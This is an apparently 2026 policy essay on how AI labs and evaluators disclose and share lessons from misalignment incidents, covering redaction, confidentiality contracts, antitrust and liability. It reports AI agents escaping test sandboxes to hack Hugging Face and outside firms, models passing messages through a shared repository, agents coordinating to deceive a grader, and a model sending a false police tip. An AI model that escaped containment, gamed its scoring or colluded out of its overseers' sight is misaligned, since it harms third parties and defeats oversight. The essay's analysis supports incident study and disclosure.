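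Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that OpenAI also said neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* objects that the company had signed an EU code with deadlines for reporting serious incidents. The objection has some force, but OpenAI had treated the wiki as a research finding rather than a security incident, and findings like this easily go unreported because they don't fit clearly into either category.

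OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* followed on September 16, together with six reports. Under the process, any employee may flag a case, and safety and alignment staff assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish a case that is ready for disclosure within six business days and one that needs a minor investigation within twelve (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). It may issue a notice before an investigation is complete, and it may delay details for security or legal reasons. Employees who disagree with a decision not to publish can appeal to senior leadership.

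Larger investigations have no fixed timetable, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) notes that these investigations are mainly for complex cases involving third parties, and that OpenAI says the Hugging Face breach would have been one of them. The breaches in Irregular's tests would presumably have been handled this way too. So the deadlines cover simpler cases but not the incidents that affect outsiders most. An early notice could fill part of this gap, if OpenAI uses it.

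The targets would still be a large improvement. According to Financial Express, OpenAI discovered the six cases between April 16 and August 9. It published them 38 to 153 days after discovering them. In one case, discovered on May 25, models had used the shared software repository to exchange messages during training. If OpenAI had published that case within twelve business days, it would have appeared by June 10, four weeks before agents that were communicating through the same repository escaped and went on to attack Hugging Face. Publication might not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI already had the information. But its staff would have had to write down what the behaviour implied, and other developers could have checked their own shared services.

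OpenAI plans to state in each report what happened, whether it caused harm, how far the investigation went, how the company discovered the behaviour, what it implies, which questions remain and what OpenAI is doing about it. This list is close to the record above but lacks a check for other organisations to run. OpenAI also cautions that the reports do not show how often misalignment occurs. In one case it found 27 altered summaries, but other developers can use that number only if they also know how many summaries OpenAI searched.

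UK AISI reported that the behaviour occurred in 10 of 122 runs. At that rate, about 35 independent runs would give a 95% chance of seeing it. UK AISI's runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, but readers still know that they wouldn't need tens of thousands of runs.

OpenAI's staff decide which cases to publish. The company wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether the published cases are typical of what employees flag.

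### The dispute over Irregular's post-mortem

Irregular's August post on the breaches is a post-mortem, a written account of an incident, its causes and the changes that follow. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, critics complained that Irregular used words such as "several" and "a handful" instead of giving the total number of incidents. Irregular's position was that there had been only one underlying issue. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, answered that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident".

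Woodward is right, and other evaluators need to know both the cause and the number of incidents. Irregular gave a rate of fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, but without the total number of simulations, this could mean one incident or dozens.

In fairness to Irregular, publishing a total might have exposed a customer. Google had not yet disclosed its three breaches, and a total higher than the publicly known number would have shown that some company had not disclosed everything. So few companies train frontier models that even an anonymous count can identify one of them.

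Woodward's objection about the cause is more useful to other evaluators. Irregular attributed the matching name to human oversight, described the domain as little known, and listed among its lessons that new domains can appear after engineers have designed an exercise. Woodward thinks only one of these can be the real cause. That seems too strict, since an engineer can easily overlook a domain because it is obscure. But a domain that appeared later calls for a different fix from one that was overlooked. Irregular wants to recheck names before each run, which would catch a domain that someone registered later. If the original check missed an existing domain, repeating it might well miss the domain again.

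The post also lacked dates, names of the people responsible for each fix and criteria an outsider could use to verify the improvements. The Record seems to be mistaken in one of its criticisms, that Irregular had not said whether anyone had notified the affected third parties. Irregular's post says that it made sure they were notified.

### METR's check on OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach gave outsiders much more access. Two METR employees and the Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for the analysis.

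METR found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents assigned work to each other, and some risked failing their own task to gather information for the group. Together they reached milestones that they could not have reached alone, so isolating agents from each other matters as well as isolating them from the internet.

METR and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI requested. The questions covered what the agents did and why, but not whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether the planned repairs would work. In terms of the model record, METR could check the conditions, the events and part of the cause, but not the fix. OpenAI had its understanding of the incident validated by outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. METR did not see OpenAI's report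 before publication and did not verify its claims.

The transcripts were so long that METR had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and METR found that they often adopted the viewpoint of the agents in the transcripts. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. METR saw no sign that the model had lied but was not confident that investigators would have noticed a lie. Using another developer's model would have avoided this conflict of interest, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's model read its transcripts.

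METR may soon review incidents at other organisations too. Anthropic has discussed giving it all the transcripts and some access to the models, which would let METR test explanations in a way it could not at OpenAI. UK AISI also intends to have METR review its incident. Reviewing all three would help METR notice shared causes, but any blind spot it has would affect all three reviews.

OpenAI had the right to remove any nonpublic information from METR's report. METR states at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted, so readers have some idea of what they are missing. It is harder for them to judge how METR's own caution affected the report. METR acknowledges that it knew the report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it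 stands by its conclusions.

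## Deciding which details to withhold

OpenAI let METR read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the Hugging Face attack, but limited how much of the models' reasoning METR could quote in public. Both decisions can be right, because how much harm a detail can do depends on who reads it. An organisation sharing a lesson therefore has to decide about each sensitive detail separately.

One transcript can contain several kinds of sensitive detail. A transcript from Irregular's exercise with the unlucky company name would probably show a working attack technique, the design of the test, the model's private reasoning and a real company's credentials. Withholding the whole transcript protects all of these, but it also hides the sequence of events, which other evaluators could use to recognise the same failure in their own records.

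### Knowledge that would help an attacker

Some details could help a reader break into a system or build a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) also warns of "attention hazards", where a publication makes people aware of a possible misuse. Even a bare result can do this. Thurnherr (2025) points out in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that leaked evaluation results could steer malicious actors towards research they would not otherwise have thought promising.

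Elicitation is a difficult case because a technique that draws out a dangerous ability for an evaluator would also work for a criminal. But without knowing the technique, another evaluator cannot tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test. Many of the experts whom the Frontier Model Forum consulted wanted developers to publish their elicitation methods, but there was too little consensus, so the Forum recommends sharing the details only within trusted networks. It suggests that developers could publish general principles or the number of hours they spent on elicitation. The hours would show how much effort the developer made, but wouldn't help other evaluators find mistakes in the method.

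Many other lessons remain almost as useful to recipients when an evaluator withholds details, as with the password that Gemini guessed. The evaluator can also publish a sample question from a biology test without naming the virus.

Delaying disclosure works for a flaw in a particular model. The Forum suggests keeping such a flaw private until the developer has patched it, or for a preset time such as 12 months. Meanwhile, trusted recipients can learn that a flaw exists without learning which model has it or how to exploit it. Waiting for the patch seems safer than a fixed period, since the flaw may still be unpatched when the period ends. Neither kind of delay helps with knowledge about making a pathogen, because no software patch can make that knowledge harmless.

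### Test questions that models could train on

A model trained on a test question may answer it correctly without having the ability the question was meant to measure. This is hard to reverse, and an evaluator may not know it has happened. But if the questions stay secret, outsiders cannot check whether they were any good.

*Model evals for dangerous capabilities* proposes a compromise in which developers share the full test privately with other developers, governments and relevant evaluators, and perhaps publish a small, partly random sample with transcripts. Random selection matters because a developer that picks its own examples can leave out the bad ones. But a small sample is likely to miss rare faults. If 2% of the questions in a large test are faulty, a random sample of ten has an 82% chance of containing none of them. Private reviewers therefore need the whole set. Once evaluators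 have retired a test, they can publish the rest of it with little downside.

Models can also learn how a test is graded. METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face case got their mistaken idea of how the scorer worked from the paper describing the benchmark. METR believes that most of the activity on the agents' message board from the evening of July 9 until the attack began focused on ways to deceive the scoring process. Hiding all grading rules would be a poor response, because other evaluators need to see the rules to find loopholes. An evaluator can also describe a faulty grader without revealing any questions, as CAISI did with CVE-Bench.

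### Trade secrets about models and training

Developers treat their models' raw reasoning and much of their training as intellectual property. A competitor might use these details to copy expensive work, so disclosing them mainly harms the developer.

METR's report on the Hugging Face attack shows how small the disputed details can be. The private version for OpenAI contained more than 100 extracts from the models' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others and marked each paraphrase with curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some figures about the transcripts and part of one agent's name. METR's report on GPT-5 had similar omissions. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that they included some longer extracts of reasoning and details of a checklist of assurances, and that none of them affected the conclusions.

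Paraphrasing usually keeps a lesson usable, but readers must then trust the investigator's interpretation. This matters most when people disagree about what a model believed. For example, Anthropic changed its account of whether Claude thought its targets were real, and readers with only a paraphrase could not have judged which account was better.

The causes of misbehaviour may lie in training data, which developers are unlikely to publish. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to search that data automatically, for example to count how often similar incidents occurred during training. An investigator could publish the count without the data, and other developers would then know whether to search their own training data.

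### Information about affected third parties

According to Irregular, the company that shared the fictional target's name had a site that lacked several common security measures, and most frontier models could easily exploit it. Publishing the company's name could have attracted human attackers before it fixed the site. Transcripts of such an attack may also contain passwords or customer data, which an evaluator should remove before sharing the transcripts.

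The owner needs the full details. Other evaluators can usually do without the victim's name, but without it they cannot tell whether several developers are describing the same victim. Shared code names would solve this. If Irregular had assigned one to each affected company and its customers had used them in their disclosures, readers could have counted the victims without identifying them.

Google notified federal authorities and the three companies Gemini had broken into, but did not name the companies publicly. According to The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*, Google also declined to say which version of Gemini was involved. Protecting the victims does not explain why it withheld the version. Knowing it could have helped other developers judge whether newer models behave better when they reach a real target.

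### Two ways to grade disclosure

The Forum's 2025 brief sorts the details of biological tests into three tiers:

| Tier | Who receives the information | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, general methods, main findings, limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and key vendors | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results |
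| 3 | Only those who need the information for a decision, such as the model's developer | Specific model vulnerabilities, training data, private test sets |

Many details can belong in different tiers depending on the results. An evaluator should normally name the models it tested, but not if one of them has an exploitable flaw that could significantly increase biological risk. Once naming models is normal, however, leaving out a name suggests that something is wrong.

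The tiers also allow more secrecy as findings become more serious. When a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, some experts want more openness so that outsiders can check the claim. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may publish little more than the overall risk level. Withholding the hazardous details is reasonable, but the public then learns less about the most worrying results than about any others.

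The tiers in the Forum's brief work fairly well for failures of method, although the Forum did not write them for this purpose. The brief puts a study's limitations in the public tier, so a developer could announce that a grader was faulty and share the affected questions only with trusted evaluators. The brief covers only biology, and the Forum describes it as its member companies' preliminary thinking.

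Cybersecurity teams use a simpler system, the *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* from FIRST, an international association of security incident response teams. The sender labels each message to show how far recipients may share it, and they need the sender's permission to share it more widely. The last column below shows what each label would have meant for the warning that Anthropic sent Irregular in July 2026.

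| Label | Who may receive the message | Effect on Anthropic's warning |
|---|---|---|
| RED | The individual recipients only | The people Anthropic contacted could not tell Irregular's other engineers |
| AMBER+STRICT | The recipient's organisation | Irregular could repair its machines but not pass the warning to other developers |
| AMBER | The recipient's organisation and its clients, if they need to know | Irregular could also warn OpenAI, Meta and Google |
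| GREEN | The wider professional community, but not through public channels | Other evaluators could check their own tests |
| CLEAR | Anyone | Irregular could publish the warning |

The difference between AMBER and AMBER+STRICT would have mattered a great deal here. FIRST lets recipients share AMBER information with their clients so that the clients can protect themselves, and the three other developers were Irregular's clients. A cautious lawyer at Anthropic might have chosen AMBER+STRICT without realising that it would stop the warning from reaching the developers that needed it.

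The labels don't expire, so a sender who wants a delayed release has to add a date. GREEN is also ambiguous unless the sender defines the community, because FIRST's default, the cybersecurity and defence community, may not include every AI evaluator. A label doesn't make the message itself less dangerous, so an AI organisation would also need something like the Forum's tiers.

### What contracts allow evaluators to say

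Suppose an evaluator finds the same fault at two developers it works with. Each finding is confidential to a different client, so under an ordinary non-disclosure agreement the evaluator may need consent from one client to warn the other, and from both to publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports on a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

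OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before METR published it in June. The two organisations had an informal understanding that the review was only to check for confidential material, and METR says the review did not change its conclusions. METR considers such reviews reasonable because they let developers share technical details with evaluators without risking their spread. But it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, since OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on nonpublic information.

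| METR's work | Control over publication | What METR could say about omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, covering February to March 2026 | Four developers approved the release of their own nonpublic information, but not the report itself | It could note them, but did so only if it considered them highly relevant |
| GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, June 2026 | OpenAI had to approve the post | It explained OpenAI's rights and said that its conclusions had not changed |
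| Review of OpenAI's monitoring, July to August 2026 | METR agreed to publish only a broad summary, and OpenAI could redact sensitive information | It could not independently disclose redactions |
| Hugging Face investigation, July to August 2026 | OpenAI could redact nonpublic information | It stated whether redactions mattered to its conclusions |

The monitoring review and the Hugging Face investigation overlapped, so for some weeks METR was working at OpenAI under two sets of rules about what it could tell readers. In the monitoring review, OpenAI received a 61-page report, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. A detailed description of a monitoring system could help someone evade it, which is a good reason not to publish the whole report. It is less clear what OpenAI protects by preventing an evaluator from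 saying that something has been left out. METR and Redwood expect more transparency in future reviews.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the closest of these to a search for shared problems, because four developers took part. The report explains that any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information, so a developer with an embarrassing fault could have left without readers knowing. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. These choices probably helped persuade four competitors to take part, but evaluators also find common faults by comparing companies.

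Pooling incidents from several sources can help an evaluator describe a pattern without attributing each case to a company. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), for example, includes a chart that combines incidents companies had reported privately with public ones and with cheating in METR's own tests. Readers may still guess which company was involved, because there are so few developers.

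The negotiations over "embedded" evaluators, who work inside a developer, could make it harder to compare findings across developers. Reuters reported in October that developers feared these evaluators would take secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The fear is understandable, but such a rule would remove the people most likely to recognise a mistake that several developers share. An evaluation organisation could perhaps place separate staff at each developer and let one colleague compare general descriptions of the faults those staff find.

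The terms were still changing in October. Reuters wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking strict editorial control as recently as October 5, although both had publicly supported evaluators' independence. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that it let evaluators it had already worked with decide what to publish, but reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it did not seek approval over whole reports and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions, which is more than the monitoring review allowed.

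Better contracts could settle some of this before anyone finds a fault. SC Media proposes requiring suppliers to notify every customer whose runs used a faulty set-up, even if another customer's test revealed the fault. The notice would list the affected runs, the control that failed and any activity on outside networks. It would not need to identify the other customer.

### Irregular's duty to its customers

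Irregular sent its private warnings within days of Anthropic's, so client confidentiality does not seem to have delayed them much. Irregular could tell each developer about its own runs without revealing anyone else's. The public account came later, in August. Irregular says it timed the post to follow its customers' statements "out of respect for their respective processes", and it names none of them. The delay may have given the customers time to check the facts and contact victims.

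The post's phrase "all relevant customers" wrongly implied that every affected developer had made its own disclosure. Irregular could have avoided this without exposing Google by saying that the post covered only customers that had made their own disclosures. A supplier that includes that sentence in every post-mortem reveals nothing about whether other customers exist.

In its post, Irregular proposes a framework for sharing transcripts but does not say what it should contain. METR's experience at OpenAI suggests that agreeing on one early would help. METR had planned a single two-day visit, but it did not get the more complete set of transcripts until its third visit. For the monitoring review, OpenAI let outside researchers use company devices that never left the building. The same arrangement could work for reading transcripts.

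A framework could specify who may read the full transcripts and who removes passwords and victims' names. It could also require the editor to replace each deleted passage with a short description before wider distribution. A redacted transcript of an Irregular run might then show that the model failed to reach an internal address, searched for the company's name online, connected to an outside site and obtained credentials there. That would be enough detail for another evaluator to look for the same pattern.

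### Whether to share or withhold by default

Two papers from 2025 propose more general rules. Thurnherr asks what the UK and US institutes should share with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. For information that would be useful to share, she asks whether it might be proprietary and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security. If both answers are no, she says the institutes should share it. If either is yes, they should keep it from the network for now, though they might give it to a trusted ally. If the answers are unclear, they should decide case by case.

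Thurnherr thinks institutes should share evaluation standards and lessons about running an institute. She places detailed evaluation methods in a "gray area" and considers detailed reports of cyber incidents at developers too sensitive for the network. She also worries that developers will tell an institute less if it shares their information too widely, at least where the law does not require them to provide it. Private evaluators face the same difficulty.

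Her categories are broad, as she acknowledges, and a failed test could belong in any of them. Whether a lesson can be shared depends on how the institute words it. "A developer's model escaped through this flaw" is too sensitive, but "test whether the machine can reach the internet before each run" meets both of her criteria. An institute that applied the categories only to whole documents would withhold both sentences.

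In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Belfield (2025) starts from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies accepted in 2024. The companies promised to be open about how they assess risk, unless openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still give the more detailed information to trusted actors, such as their home governments. Belfield applies this to plans for training new models. For example, a company might publicly confirm that its security is adequate but describe the measures only to its government.

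The Forum's tiers reverse the burden of proof, widening the audience only when there is high confidence that doing so is safe. That default suits biological knowledge, where one mistake could be irreversible. For trade secrets, Belfield's default seems better, because the likely harm from disclosing too much is a commercial loss. But his test has a practical weakness. He repeatedly says that someone must weigh the costs of disclosure against the benefits, without saying who. At present the company usually does this, and it bears the costs while most of the benefits go to others.

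### Secrecy and embarrassment

An organisation that decides for itself what to withhold can also hide its embarrassing mistakes. Google's seven weeks of silence show that it can withhold information without a safety reason. By August, Anthropic and OpenAI had published the cause of the breaches in Irregular's tests. Google eventually confirmed its own without revealing passwords, victims or trade secrets, and it could have done so sooner.

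Google told reporters that the events did not require disclosure, though it never claimed that disclosure would be dangerous. It compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company rewards outsiders for finding flaws in its systems. The comparison is weak because a company with a bug bounty invites outsiders to look for flaws, and there is no sign that these three companies had invited Gemini to do so. Google had told the companies that needed to make repairs, but it decided that nobody else needed to know, and it had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion.

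Withholding details to protect reputations can still be legitimate. FIRST lists risk to reputation among the reasons for using RED or AMBER, and organisations that expect public blame for every admission will probably admit less. This is a reason to hide a name or limit the audience, but not to keep the lesson from people who could act on it.

Readers are right to be suspicious when the organisation under investigation controls the redactions. But METR's published report on the Hugging Face attack contradicts OpenAI's first explanation of why the agents attacked, so one commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* went too far in arguing that nobody could call the report independent because OpenAI could remove content and withdraw future access. The report also runs to 91 pages, while OpenAI's post-mortem has 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report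 on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had the chance to redact the longer report, so it evidently did not consider the extra detail too dangerous to publish.

Whoever withholds a detail could record what harm they expect from disclosing it, who may still see it and what would end the restriction. This would make it harder to cite safety when the real reason is embarrassment. An outsider could later check a condition such as "until the developer patches the flaw". The outsider would also need to read the full version and be free to say whether the omissions matter. METR had that freedom in the Hugging Face investigation but not in the monitoring review.

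## Competition, antitrust law and liability

An organisation may keep a lesson to itself even when sharing it would endanger nobody. Writing it up takes staff time, admitting a mistake is embarrassing, and rivals benefit without having made the mistake themselves. The organisation's lawyers may also worry that talking to a competitor breaks antitrust law, or that a frank account will be used against the organisation in a lawsuit.

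### An example with two companies

Suppose two developers, A and B, each find one lesson per round. Passing a lesson on costs the sharer 2, and the lesson is worth 5 to the company that receives it. (The numbers are invented.)

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A loses 2, B gets 5 |
| A withholds | A gets 5, B loses 2 | Both get 0 |

A is better off by 2 if it withholds, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So in a single exchange neither shares, although each would have gained 3 if both had shared.

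Repeated exchange can change this. Suppose each company shares until the other withholds, then stops sharing with it for good. If the chance of another round is always δ, a company that keeps sharing can expect 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which equals 3/(1 − δ). A company that withholds gets 5 once and nothing afterwards. A company therefore does at least as well by sharing if 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5, which means δ ≥ 2/5. This threshold equals the cost of sharing divided by the value of the lesson.

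If each shared lesson brings a 1% chance of a lawsuit that would cost 400, the average cost of sharing rises from 2 to 6. The chance of a further round would then have to be at least 6/5 to sustain sharing, which is impossible. Even if both companies always shared, each would lose 1 per round, so no promise or threat could keep them sharing. A legal protection that cut the average cost of sharing to 4 would make sharing possible again, but only if the chance of a further round were at least 4/5.

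The threshold is easier to meet in larger groups. The Frontier Model Forum has piloted sharing among six companies. If each company's write-up reaches the other five, each can receive lessons worth 25 per round, and even at a cost of 6 the threshold is only 6/25. This assumes a constant legal risk, but the risk probably grows somewhat with the number of recipients, because each holds another copy that could leak.

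This reasoning rests on a weak assumption, that a company knows when its rival is withholding. During Google's seven weeks of silence, other developers had no obvious way to tell whether it was withholding or had nothing to report. Suppose each of our two companies finds a lesson in a given round only with probability *q*, and the exchange still ends after any round in which either shares nothing. The relationship is then worth *V* = 3*q* + δ*q*²*V* at the start of a round, since it continues only if both have something to share. Giving up 2 to preserve it is worthwhile if δ*qV* is at least 2, which requires δ*q*² ≥ 2/5. Even if another round were certain (δ = 1), each company would need to find a new lesson in at least 63% of rounds.

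Serious test failures are probably rare enough that honest companies would often have nothing to report, so strictly punishing silence would soon exclude them from sharing. But if companies never punish silence, any of them can withhold findings without consequence. Sharing is easier to sustain when a third party, such as a supplier with several customers or an evaluator with access to the transcripts, can see whether a company has anything to report.

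### What competitors can tell each other in the US

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that courts judge agreements between competitors by one of two standards. They usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output as illegal "per se", without weighing the companies' reasons. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. The Department of Justice (DOJ), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring cases.

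Felstead thinks that most safety cooperation, including the exchange of incident reports, would probably be lawful under the rule of reason. The danger is that developers may also share prices, release dates, product strategies or customer data, which can help competitors coordinate even without an agreement. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a law-firm note from October 2026, similarly distinguishes technical facts, such as vulnerabilities and incident reports, from discussions of capabilities or release timing. The table below applies these distinctions to invented messages between developers.

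| Message | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Our supplier's test machines could reach the internet." | Low | It describes a technical fault |
| "This grader passes models that only crash the server." | Low | It concerns a test method |
| "Our unreleased model scored 80% on this test." | Higher | A rival could infer what the company will soon sell |
| "We're delaying our release until March to fix this." | High | It reveals a release plan |
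| "Let's both delay our releases until we've fixed this." | Highest | It proposes a joint limit on output |

The unreleased model's score is the difficult case, because other developers may need to know about a dangerous new ability. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers such abilities. The Forum says it designed the agreement to comply with antitrust law. Under the agreement, recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes.

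Each company can act on a lesson independently. A developer that hears about a faulty environment and pauses its own tests has not made an agreement with anyone. Felstead sees more risk in a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers would promise a common auditor to pause certain work whenever another developer's model failed a dangerous-capability test. One company's failure would then limit another's output, although Felstead thinks an independent auditor and objective tests would give the companies an argument for being judged under the rule of reason. Companies can avoid this problem by sharing what to check and letting each recipient make its own release decisions.

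Sharing information through an intermediary can still carry antitrust risk. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) describes two US appeals court rulings on pricing software that depended on whether the software pooled competitors' non-public information. In February 2026 the UK's competition authority began investigating whether hotel chains had shared information through a common data provider. These cases have little in common with a warning about a broken grader, but an evaluator that works for several developers should still keep release dates out of any warning it passes between them.

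### How EU law differs

In the US, a plaintiff suing under Section 1 has to prove an agreement, and courts have refused to treat parallel behaviour alone as an agreement. The European Commission can act against a wider range of conduct. Mayer Brown reports, in connection with pricing algorithms, that a senior Commission official considers concerted practices or an exchange of information sufficient. So a developer that mentions its release date at a safety meeting may create a competition law problem in the EU even if no one promises anything in return.

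The European Commission has also fined carmakers about a billion dollars because, after working together on reducing emissions, they agreed not to do better than the law required (Clubic, *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*). AI developers could make the same mistake if they moved from comparing test methods to agreeing that nobody would test beyond a common minimum. Roger Alford, a former DOJ antitrust official whom Clubic cites, thinks an agreement not to deploy safety measures could bring similar accusations in the US.

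EU law is stricter in some ways, but it also has block exemptions, which clear whole categories of agreement in advance. Felstead suggests that researchers examine whether these exemptions could protect safety cooperation.

### Felstead's proposals

To remove the legal uncertainty without legalising cartels, Felstead proposes, among other things, extending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993. This law guarantees that joint research ventures carried out under a contract are judged under the rule of reason. For companies that notify the government, it also limits damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss. It already covers testing and the exchange of research information, so a contract to share test failures might qualify. Companies that only want to share lessons don't need Felstead's amendment, which would permit temporary, reviewable pauses in development.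 Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* agrees that the current law protects such pauses only in part.

Congress could instead pass a new exemption modelled on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Law Reform Institute has drafted one that would cover information exchanged to prevent, investigate or mitigate a "frontier model risk". The DOJ and FTC could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. Of Felstead's options, this one best suits sharing lessons, and it would also protect companies from private antitrust suits. However, he acknowledges that gridlock in Congress makes new legislation difficult.

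The DOJ and FTC could act without Congress. From 2000 until December 2024, they had guidelines on collaboration between competitors, with "safety zones" for groups holding no more than 20% of a market or facing at least three comparable research efforts. Those limits would not help much in a field with so few leading developers. Felstead therefore suggests new guidelines with a specific safe harbour for AI safety research, or a joint statement like the one the agencies issued on cybersecurity in 2014. A company can also describe its plans to the DOJ and request a business review letter. The DOJ may reply that it doesn't intend to sue, that it would sue, or that it won't say, and the last reply could leave the company more worried. None of this guidance would bind private plaintiffs or a later administration.

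### The response since September 2026

The DOJ and FTC asked for comments on new collaboration guidelines in February 2026. They had issued no replacement by July, according to *The "Safety" Cartel*. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow frontier development together and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

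The agencies were unenthusiastic. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said, as a personal opinion, that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Stanley Woodward, who heads the DOJ's antitrust division, was more open. He said the government was considering whether to update its cybersecurity guidance for AI, but that no frontier developer had asked him for a meeting (Perfil, *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*). By October 7, companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators, seeking a broad exemption to permit a coordinated slowdown (Koenig 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

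No new guidance or exemption for safety cooperation seems to have followed by mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked its panel of antitrust experts about the issue. Most of the experts whose answers appear in the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but saw some value in agency guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries adopting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Smaller AI companies have a similar fear. Aidan Gomez of Cohere objected to a few large companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

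These objections are reasonable against a joint slowdown but much weaker against sharing information about test failures. The large developers asked for permission to do both, which may have made ordinary lesson-sharing look more legally risky than it is.

On September 18, four subscribers to AI services filed a lawsuit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow down. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely largely on the executives' public statements of September 12 and do not object to any company slowing down by itself. The complaint, as reported, does not challenge the exchange of safety lessons. Still, plaintiffs can sue whatever the agencies think, and a cautious lawyer will notice that one day of public endorsements was enough to start a case.

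It is hard to tell how much antitrust law has discouraged sharing. Felstead writes that developers avoid deep cooperation out of fear, but his direct evidence is mainly Anthropic's requests for clearer rules. He also describes OpenAI and Anthropic testing each other's public models in 2025. OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) mentions reports from April that the same three companies were working together to stop Chinese competitors from copying their models. Rivals can evidently cooperate when they all expect to gain, so antitrust law is a poor excuse for not telling each other about a misconfigured test machine.

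### A candid post-mortem as evidence

Liability is probably the better reason for caution. A good post-mortem explains what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that the same information can help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor establish what the company knew and when.

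Other developers can learn from OpenAI's account of the warnings it had before the Hugging Face breach which warnings deserve a faster response. But a lawyer for someone harmed by the breach could also cite the account to argue that OpenAI should have seen it coming.

Dates in a disclosure are particularly useful both to other developers and to critics of the company that disclosed them. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and notified the police in early October. Another developer can use those dates to consider how long its own monitoring might miss such an event. The police used them to criticise a delay of roughly two months.

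Investors may also sue if a company misled them about a problem that later reduced the value of their shares. An internal post-mortem could show that managers knew about the problem while publicly describing their tests as secure. This risk grows as developers sell shares to the public, and Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026. But keeping the lesson private carries the same risk, and publishing it promptly makes it harder for investors to claim later that the company hid the problem.

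A record of a failure can even help the company. In December 2026 the DOJ issued a memo on companies' use of AI (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). The memo cites a White House accord under which companies should have strict internal controls, notice problems quickly and fix them. A company could use a thorough post-mortem to show prosecutors that it had done so.

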